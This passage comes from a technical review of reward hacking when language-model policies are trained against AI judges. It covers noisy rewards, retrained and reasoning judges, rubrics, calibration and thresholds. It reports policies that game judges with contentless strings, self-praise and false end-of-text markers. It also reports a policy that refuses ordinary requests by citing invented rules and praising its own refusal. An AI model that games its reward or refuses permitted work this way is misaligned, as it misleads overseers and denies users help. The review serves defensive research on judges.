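With a 20% chance of flipping a whole group of answers, the policy still gets 60% of the original signal on average, in the right direction. Flipping answers separately changes their order within the group, and this lowered the best score more. With a flip probability of 10%, that score averaged 0.864 when the researchers flipped answers separately, 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, and 0.900 when the tests were accurate.

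None of these errors favoured a particular kind of answer, and the researchers drew new errors each time the policy saw a problem, so a wrong answer that earned a reward once by luck was no more likely than any other wrong answer to earn it again. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. The noise also never changed the reward for an answer with no code block, which was fixed at −0.25, so a contentless answer such as a blank or a bare "Thought process:" could not benefit from a flipped result.

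Their results are therefore compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues. Random errors can leave $J$ well above zero, while a judge with the same overall FPR may accept one string often enough for a policy to learn to rely on it.

The same study includes two runs with language-model judges, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. The policy's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge accepted more incorrect ones. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with reward hacking, though with one run per judge they couldn't identify what the policy was exploiting.

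Even random error isn't always harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% with accurate rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%. At that rate $J$ is still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so most of the evidence that models tolerate random error comes from one family.

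## Training judges to reject contentless answers, and letting them reason

A contentless string can spread only if the judge accepts it often enough, so the most direct remedy is to retrain the judge to reject such strings. Zhao and colleagues did this after their audit, and it worked on the strings they tested. Another remedy is to train the judge to reason before scoring. Liu and colleagues tried this without reference answers, but the policy they examined most closely earned high scores by refusing harmless requests.

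### Retraining with first sentences

Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. Each example holds a question, a reference answer, an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, and a yes-or-no verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same model that served as the judge in the collapsed run. They then made 20,000 more examples in four steps:

1. They drew 20,000 questions at random from the set.
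2. They had GPT-4o-mini solve each question step by step, with each sentence on its own line.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution.
4. They labelled every one of these sentences NO.

In a typical first sentence, the solver states only that they need to find the mode, median and average of some donations. Such sentences can be labelled without a grader because the opening of a worked solution rarely contains the answer. It might on a very easy question, so a few labels could be wrong. The researchers checked that the new examples included none of the ten strings from their audit, so the audit could still be used as a test.

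They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for one pass over all 180,000 examples, training each model to output the given verdict without reasoning first. The table compares the results with two other 7B judges. Multi-sub RM is the most useful comparison because its developers trained the same 7B model on the same 160,000 examples, without the added sentences. VerifyBench and its harder version are public tests of judges that have reference answers. All figures are percentages except kappa, which measures agreement with human verdicts.

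| Judge | Average FPR | Worst FPR | Kappa | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not retrained | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| Multi-sub RM, 7B | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| Retrained 7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 94.45 | 84.40 |
| Retrained 32B | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 95.15 | 86.80 |

The retrained judges grade ordinary answers about as well as GPT-4o, which scored 94.15 and 84.30 on the two versions of VerifyBench. Training them to reject 20,000 sentences therefore did not make them reject correct answers in large numbers, which was the obvious risk.

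The 7B model's false-positive rate fell from 12.6% to 1.1% with ordinary training on a large set of graded answers, and from 1.1% to 0.1% with the added sentences. The second drop is a tenfold reduction and matters for the worst case, but ordinary training alone provides most of the benefit. Some of the first drop may also come from the prompt, because Multi-sub RM and the retrained judges use a differently worded prompt from the general-purpose models.

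Nearly all of the improvement from the added sentences was on NaturalReasoning, where reference answers are often long. On the other four test sets, Multi-sub RM already accepted contentless answers at an average rate of 0.1% or less. On NaturalReasoning its average was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the retrained 7B judge. The rate fell from 10.9% to 2.0% for "Thought process:", from 11.0% to 2.9% for a colon, and from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space. The added examples were all sentences, yet the judge also improved on the colon and the blank space, so it had learned something broader than a list of openers.

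The 32B judge did less well, averaging 3.6% on NaturalReasoning and accepting a period there 5.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Multi-sub RM. Zhao and colleagues did not train a 32B judge without the added sentences, so it isn't clear how much the sentences helped at that size.

The 160,000 verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts about two thirds of contentless strings. The training probably worked anyway because most of the graded answers were genuine attempts, which the model judges reliably, so few of its mistakes about blanks and openers got into the data. A developer who used a judge to label answers from a collapsed run, then retrained it on those labels, would probably make it worse.

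Zhao and colleagues describe the new judges as safe to use in reinforcement learning, but they report no policy trained against either one. There is reason to think these ten strings would not become more common during such training. The retrained 7B judge's highest false-acceptance rate is 2.9%, so GRPO could favor a string only on questions where the judge accepts fewer than 3% of the policy's answers. This reasoning doesn't cover strings outside the audit, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases at the end of an answer, such as a show of checking the work, may also need attention.

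### Small judges that give only a verdict

Researchers have trained policies against xVerify, a family of judges built in a similar way. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted a judge that could find the final answer in a long piece of reasoning and compare it with a reference. They collected answers from 19 language models to questions from 24 test sets. GPT-4o labelled every answer twice, using a different prompt each time. People checked any answer whose two labels disagreed, as well as the harder mathematics problems in the training data.

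They then varied how the answers were written by renumbering multiple-choice options, replacing mathematical answers with three to five equivalent expressions, and rewording the sentence that states the final answer in more than 1,000 ways. This produced 43,204 training examples, which they used to fine-tune 14 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All the models were more than 95% accurate on the researchers' test sets. The variations teach a judge which differences in form to ignore, but none of them adds answers without content.

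The xVerify judges resist such answers anyway. The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned accepted "{" on most problems, while xVerify-0.5B almost never did, even though the two performed similarly on ordinary answers. On answers that fixed rules had rejected, both had a TPR of 62%, and 79% of xVerify-0.5B's acceptances were correct, compared with 73% of the other judge's. These scores would give a developer little reason to expect the two to differ so much on "{".

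This resistance held up in training. Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify-3B and saw no sign of reward hacking. It finished at 21.7% on the 2024 AIME competition problems, compared with a best of 15.3% for the policy trained on rules alone and 17.8% for the one trained with the fine-tuned judge. Lyu and colleagues ran a harder test with xVerify-0.5B. They first taught six policies to produce contentless and other bad answers, then trained three of them against the judge on hard problems and three on easy ones. None exploited the judge in 300 steps.

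Multi-sub RM, the two judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained, and xVerify all learned from labelled examples to give a verdict straight away, and they rarely accept contentless strings. General-Verifier and Omni-Judge were also trained to grade, but they write out some analysis, and in the audit both accepted contentless strings around 10% of the time or more on average. The general-purpose judges in the audit had no such training and gave only verdicts, and they also did badly. Training in grading and giving a verdict straight away may therefore work better together than either does alone. However, this comparison covers only a few judges with different training data, and nobody has varied one factor at a time.

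All of these judges need a reference answer. xVerify is for questions with a definite answer, so it can't grade essays or advice.

### Judges that reason, without reference answers

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale ran the most thorough test so far of whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against on open-ended tasks. Their gold grader was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used those scores to train two kinds of judge from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

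The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning as well as its scores, which is called distillation. They then had a round of GRPO, in which a judge that gave the score $\hat{s}$ when the gold grader gave $s$ earned

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

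or −1 if its output contained no valid score. A judge that was three points out would therefore earn 0.89. This round mainly taught the judges to format their output properly.

The researchers then trained three policies against the judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and ran for up to 1,200 steps. A full run with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours, and the judge needed as many processors as the policy. The gold grader periodically scored the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

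Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking by the end of training. Most reached the judge's maximum reward of 9 while their scores from the gold grader fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak in the gold score, much as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

A KL penalty didn't help either. The researchers tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the largest non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, and all four runs showed similar reward hacking.

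By contrast, when policies were trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, their gold-grader scores rose along with the training reward, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. The table shows the main variants. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and the gold grader on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies under the gold grader |
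|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below the distilled 8B judge with full reasoning |

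A judge's agreement with the gold grader on fixed answers poorly predicted how well policies trained against that judge would score. The distilled 4B judge agreed with the gold grader slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning judge did, but policies trained against the 4B judge scored far higher.

### High scores for refusing

The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same pattern throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, claimed they broke a rule that it had made up, and added a note approving of its own refusal. The gold grader accepted both the rule and the note as valid and gave the answers high marks.

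These replies are long, so they aren't contentless in the way that "Thought process:" is, but they are no more useful than a blank page to someone who asked for an essay. They are the clearest case so far of a judge with no reference answer giving full marks to replies that don't answer the question.

The judge's instructions already said to treat answers written to win a high score as very poor. The gold grader still failed to catch this trick after the researchers rewrote the prompt to target it. The trick also worked on a different grader in a different format. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public test in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on the harder, more technical prompts.

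Both graders date from 2025, so a current model might do better. A more general problem is that the experiment chose a gold grader that had also taught the judge. Answers that exploit a weakness the judge learned from it would raise both the training reward and the gold score, so a rising gold score is weak evidence that the answers are getting better.

The distillation tests fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without showing them the gold grader's reasoning. Policies trained against these judges still earned high training rewards, but the gold grader marked them down. The 4B judge trained this way agreed with the gold grader almost as well as the distilled one did (85.1 against 85.9), so the outcomes probably differed because of what the distilled judge learned about the gold grader's reasoning. A policy could find weaknesses in the undistilled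 judge that the gold grader didn't share, whereas the distilled judge and the gold grader had some weaknesses in common. The researchers interpreted the result more favourably, as a sign that detailed supervision makes better judges, and both interpretations could be true.

More reasoning also led to higher gold scores. The researchers distilled 8B judges from the gold grader at three settings, which produced about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge reached high training rewards soonest and had the worst reward hacking. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, slowed the decline in gold scores but did not stop it. A Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned without special training quickly gave its policies high rewards, but their gold scores improved only a little.

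So asking a judge to reason before it scores is not enough by itself. This is consistent with the mixed results Zhao and colleagues got from combining step-by-step prompts with voting, although their judges had reference answers.

Pairwise judges showed the same pattern. The researchers trained 8B judges to pick the better of two answers, and the reasoning judge agreed with the gold grader on 94.8% of pairs, compared with 90.0% for the non-reasoning judge. The Llama policy trained against the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking. The policy trained against the reasoning judge did very well under the gold grader. On Arena-Hard-V2, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. This is the policy that invented extra requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as part of the user's request. It also used false end-of-text markers and repeatedly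 praised its own answer.

### Whether rubrics help

A rubric replaces one overall impression with several narrower questions, which should make tricks less likely to raise a judge's score. To test this, Liu and colleagues had the gold grader write a rubric for each prompt and gave the rubrics to the 14B non-reasoning judge. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the gold grader from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, they added only two points, and the policies trained against the judge still showed reward hacking.

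In that study, the judge used the rubric as guidance for a single score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied the more common design, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and the reward is the sum of the verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which Liu and colleagues used as their gold grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that was not used in training checked the answers.

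Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. This is their main measure, and it reflects what the policy has just learned. The table shows how it changed.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

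With the weak judge, then, the panel did not recognize most of the later gains. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. A better judge made a large difference here, though each setting had only one run.

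Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a criterion, and in 29% the judge accepted something related to the criterion that didn't satisfy it. In the remaining 35%, which are the most relevant to contentless answers, the judge gave credit for something the answer never said. In about half of these, it inferred the missing claim from context, much like the judge that put 0.3 inside an empty bracket. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

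Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something that matters. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

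The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for errors and other things to avoid. During training, the policy went from including 28% of the things it should contain to 43%, but it got no better at avoiding the things it shouldn't. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Emphasizing required content therefore gives some protection against blank answers but can encourage long, less accurate ones.

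Some of a judge's preferences have nothing to do with the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences in a judge. Gupta and Joshi's figure of six exploited biases out of eight comes from this experiment. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, then checked it for one feature, and the reward went up by 0.5 if the feature was there. The features were certain words, a particular format, blessing phrases and praise for the answer itself. The researchers tested each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

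In the six cases of exploitation, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score stalled or fell. The policy took 478 steps to pick up self-praise in the instruction-following runs, compared with 116 for the favoured words, but self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when the researchers planted no bias, but fell to 36.1 when self-praise earned a bonus. The policy never exploited the bonus in the other two of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, which were blessing phrases in the instruction-following runs and the favoured format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely on those tasks, which fits the evidence that propensity matters.

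The bonus was added to the rubric score, so improving the rubric could not have removed it. The experiment therefore shows how a policy responds to a biased judge, not how often rubric judges are biased. A problem seen in the work on reasoning judges also appeared here. After training on the instruction-following data, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias, though it was much worse at following instructions. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favors self-praise.

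Other work tries to change how the rubric is turned into a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easy ones. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit only if the answer meets every criterion in a group. In the Moon example, a rubric could pair "does not claim that the Moon is motionless" with "says how often the Moon turns", so a blank answer would get no credit for merely avoiding the error. The standard formula in that paper also raises any negative reward to zero, so the wrong answer about the Moon would tie with "Thought process:" instead of scoring below it.

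*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy's target keeps changing slightly. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins. Both address weaknesses in a fixed rubric, but neither would help much with a judge that credits a blank answer on most criteria, because the judge would make the same mistake on any selection of them.

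### Known strings and new exploits

Retraining suits contentless answers because developers can define them in advance. An answer that stops after its first sentence is wrong for almost any question, so Zhao and colleagues could make 20,000 examples without knowing which string a policy would find. This method doesn't work for refusals, since some refusals are correct. A judge that learned to reject all of them would push the policy to comply with dangerous requests. To tell a good refusal from a bad one, the judge has to work out whether the rule the refusal cites is real, which gpt-oss-120b failed to do.

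New exploits can also take longer to appear than most tests allow. The two studies that trained policies against xVerify report results for 300 and 550 steps. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gold scores didn't rise sharply until step 700 or later. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the amount of data per step differs between studies, but a short run may end before the policy finds the exploits that take more searching.

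Liu and colleagues recommend updating judges as new exploits turn up, for instance by training them on the outputs they wrongly scored highly, but someone has to notice those outputs first. In their experiment, the training reward and the gold score were both rising, and people saw that the policy had stopped helping only when they read its answers.

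## Checking and calibrating a judge before and during training

Many judges can give a probability that an answer is correct instead of a yes or no. Developers can check a judge's calibration, meaning how accurate those probabilities are. They also have to set a threshold, the probability an answer must reach to earn a reward. A well-calibrated judge can still do harm if the threshold is wrong.

### Calibration and thresholds

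A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|B_b|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b) \right|$$

The developer sorts $n$ answers into $B$ bins by the probability the judge assigns to each answer being correct. For each bin, $\text{conf}(B_b)$ is the average assigned probability and $\text{acc}(B_b)$ is the share of answers that human labelers marked correct. Suppose a judge assigns 0.9 to 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 20 are correct. The gap between assigned probability and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers,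 so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

A low ECE is little evidence that a judge scores contentless answers correctly, because ECE is an average. If one answer in 1,000 is "Thought process:" and the judge gives it a 95% chance of being correct, the mistake adds at most about 0.001 to the ECE. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) also points out that a judge that gives every answer the same probability has an ECE of zero if that probability equals the overall share of correct answers. Such a judge would be useless in GRPO because it would make every group a tie.

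Developers usually calibrate a judge by adjusting the probabilities it outputs. Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled answers, and Platt scaling also adds an offset. Both leave the order of the answers unchanged, so a judge that rates "Thought process:" above a genuine attempt will still do so after calibration. Temperature scaling also never moves an answer's probability across 50%.

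After calibrating a judge, you still have to choose a threshold for accepting answers. Raising it lowers both the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR), so the best threshold depends on how accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones each affect what the policy learns.

### Calibrated probabilities as rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor used the calibrated probability itself as the reward, so they needed no threshold. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer, estimated the probability that an answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. They asked the judge with the options in both orders, averaged the results and applied Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table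 shows the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary yes-or-no probabilities from the same base model, calibrated | 75.5 |
| Judge with the added output layer, calibrated | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

The judge did as well as the answer key, and the random reward shows that training alone didn't cause the gain. The experiment is weaker evidence that calibration helps, because both judges went through the same calibration and no run used an uncalibrated judge. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the noise.

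The researchers measured calibration on the policy's own answers during training, which matters more than calibration on a fixed dataset. They checked every sample against the answer key but gave the result no weight in the reward. Over 25,600 samples, the better judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the other. The average reward from the better judge stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the policy had not learned to inflate it.

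The calibration did not hold on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy trained with the judge reached 74.1% and the one trained with the answer key reached 75.3%, but one run of each is not enough to establish a difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. A contentless answer can also increase reward the most on hard problems, so overconfidence there is a particular concern.

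*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates judge scores by fitting them to true outcomes on a labelled subset. It uses the calibrated scores to estimate how well a finished system performs, not to train one.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

Developers often want to estimate how many of a policy's answers are correct from the judge's verdicts alone. With yes-or-no verdicts, the acceptance rate is the same as the policy's average reward, which is $\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,c$ when a share $c$ of the answers is correct. Solving for $c$ gives

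$$c = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, an observed acceptance rate of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.10)/0.85, or 0.35.

This works only if the judge still accepts the policy's wrong answers at the measured FPR, which developers normally measure on ordinary wrong answers. Suppose the policy collapses to a string that the judge accepts 90% of the time. The formula then gives an estimate of (0.90 − 0.10)/0.85, or 94% correct, when none of the answers are. The next table shows a gradual collapse, assuming the policy's genuine attempts remain 35% correct.

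| Contentless share of answers | Observed acceptance | Corrected estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| 10% | 45% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 18% |
| 100% | 90% | 94% | 0% |

The estimate rises as the policy gets worse. Judging more answers would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. An estimate above 100% would reveal the problem, but here that would happen only if the judge accepted more than 95% of the answers.

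A judge's error rates can change a lot without any collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a judge without reference answers whose false positive rate (FPR) rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. The study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, but its result is a good reason to measure the FPR again on the policy's recent answers. This requires trusted labels, which a developer can also use to measure the policy's accuracy directly.

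### Correcting the rewards

The same formula can correct each reward before the policy learns from it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the reward $\tilde{r}$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.12. Averaged over the judge's errors, the reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

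Standard GRPO cancels this correction because it computes the same advantages whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.06 and −0.12. The researchers therefore either skip dividing by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what it would have been with error-free rewards.

The training experiments tested this with reward models whose scores were converted into yes-or-no verdicts. To estimate the error rates, 20% of the questions were set aside. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the version without the division.

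| Policy | Reward model | FPR (%) | TPR (%) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0 | 60.8 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0 | 60.8 | 52.5 | 59.2 |

On programming problems the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1.

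The correction does less than its formula suggests. The experiments used one pair of error rates for all questions, so subtracting the FPR from every reward has no effect once GRPO subtracts the group's average. If GRPO doesn't also divide by the group's standard deviation, the correction only multiplies the result by 1/(TPR − FPR), which is 1.18 in the example and about 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which may explain part of the gains.

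The correction would therefore increase the advantage of a contentless string that already had a positive one. The estimated rates wouldn't reveal this problem. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers for their mathematics estimates by changing numbers in correct ones, so the 2.0% false positive rate applies to near misses and doesn't measure how often the judge accepts "Thought process:".

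Another correction has similar limits. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. It estimates this share during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small judge. With real checkers, the method added 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang (2026) gave it the true error rates in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, but it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. Half of their reference answers were wrong, and the wrong ones were mistakes that the starting policy tended to make. These errors therefore depended on the question, while the method assumes that errors don't. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

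### Lenient and strict thresholds

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) is the largest study of thresholds in training. It covers 814 runs in which Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5. With an accurate judge, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the policy is more likely to be right than wrong.

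Each run trained a model with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions from one of three trivia datasets, with a strong KL penalty ($\beta$ = 0.2), and tested it on about 750 other questions. The main judges were open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters that received the question and the model's answer but no reference answer. For comparison, other runs based the reward on an answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a judge that had the reference answer.

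The researchers started each judge at a threshold of 0.5 and then raised it. At one setting, the judge accepted as many of the untrained policy's answers as the answer key did. At the other two, it accepted about 50% and 35% of them. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA questions, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. The break-even column gives the chance of being right above which answering would earn more than "I don't know", if the judge's errors were random. It is calculated with the correction formula, using the error rates and 0.5 in place of the observed rate.

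| Threshold | FPR (%) | TPR (%) | Break-even chance | "I don't know" on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 49 | 87 | 3% | 1 |
| 0.798 | 18 | 74 | 57% | 26 |
| 0.940 | 6 | 58 | 85% | 48 |
| 0.982 | 2 | 44 | None | 61 |

At the lowest threshold, almost any guess was worth making, and the policy learned to answer nearly everything. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training on the answer key. At the highest threshold, even an answer that was certainly right scored only 0.44 on average, so "I don't know" scored higher. When graded against the true answers on a scale of 0 to 100, the policy scored 81.7 at the lowest threshold and 69.0 at the highest, compared with 80.7 before training.

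### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

At the highest threshold, the policy still answered 39% of the new questions because the judge's rejections were concentrated on some kinds of question, and the policy learned which ones.

Yue and Vance tested this with questions about the capitals of 270 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions were in the training set. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the Qwen judge, it refused to name many of the former capitals it had known: 42% at a threshold of 0.798, 88% at 0.940 and 98% at 0.982. It still answered almost all the present-day questions.

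The judge often assigned a high probability to correct answers that were still rejected. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strictest setting required more than 98%. Better calibration wouldn't have prevented such rejections, because the threshold excluded even answers that were justifiably rated as probably correct.

Llama correctly answered only twelve questions about former states among the 750 training questions, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. To test whether so few questions could matter, the researchers replaced the live judge with a fixed copy of another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. The table shows the share of known former capitals that each resulting policy refused to name.

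| Rejected answers among the twelve | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

Each figure is the average of two runs, which sometimes differed widely. With none of the twelve rejected, Llama refused 9% in one run and 54% in the other. The effect was even clearer with a more lenient set of verdicts, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With these verdicts, Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the twelve answers were accepted and 90% when they were rejected, but said "I don't know" to only 6–8% of other new questions.

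The policies could still produce the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions it had refused. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the lost answers either, because policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused about as many questions they could answer, spread over other kinds of question.

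### What spreads to new questions

Yue and Vance also tested what happens when a judge rewards wrong answers. In one experiment, they rewarded a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula with no visible pattern. By the end of training, 83–85% of the policies' wrong answers on the training questions earned a reward. On new questions the figure was 35–36%, no better than chance, because the policies had memorized the rewarded mistakes question by question.

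A string with no content is different because it can earn a reward on any question. The researchers did not directly test blank or punctuation-only answers, but the effects of rewarding an answer's form carried over to new questions. When they rewarded long answers, the policies wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. In a run with no KL penalty, a policy trained with the Granite judge answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which the judge accepted.

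Too many false rejections can cause a different kind of collapse. On one dataset, the answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they didn't match its short reference strings. In four of the six Qwen runs with that key, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. Those replies correctly received 0.5, so the collapse came from the low reward for correct answers.

The researchers' alternative needs no judge. Before training, they sample 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agree, that answer becomes the key; otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. On average, this method scored within 0.2 points of using the real answer key, and policies refused only 9–11% of questions about former capitals they had known. It did worse for Qwen on one dataset, where the policy was overconfident, so developers need some labelled answers to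 choose the cutoff. Because the key is fixed before training, a contentless string earns no reward unless the untrained policy gave it in at least 20 of the 32 samples.

All of this evidence comes from short factual questions, and the researchers compiled the list of capitals themselves. But the check they recommend takes little effort. Before training, a developer can take answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, or that a person has confirmed, and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question.

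### Testing a judge before training

The most direct way to test whether a judge accepts contentless answers is to submit some. Lyu and colleagues gave a judge each of their strings on 471 problems. They used the same prompt, settings and answer extraction as in training, so the judge received exactly what it would later receive from the policy. If a judge rejects a string on all 471 problems, its true false-positive rate for that string is probably below about 0.6%.

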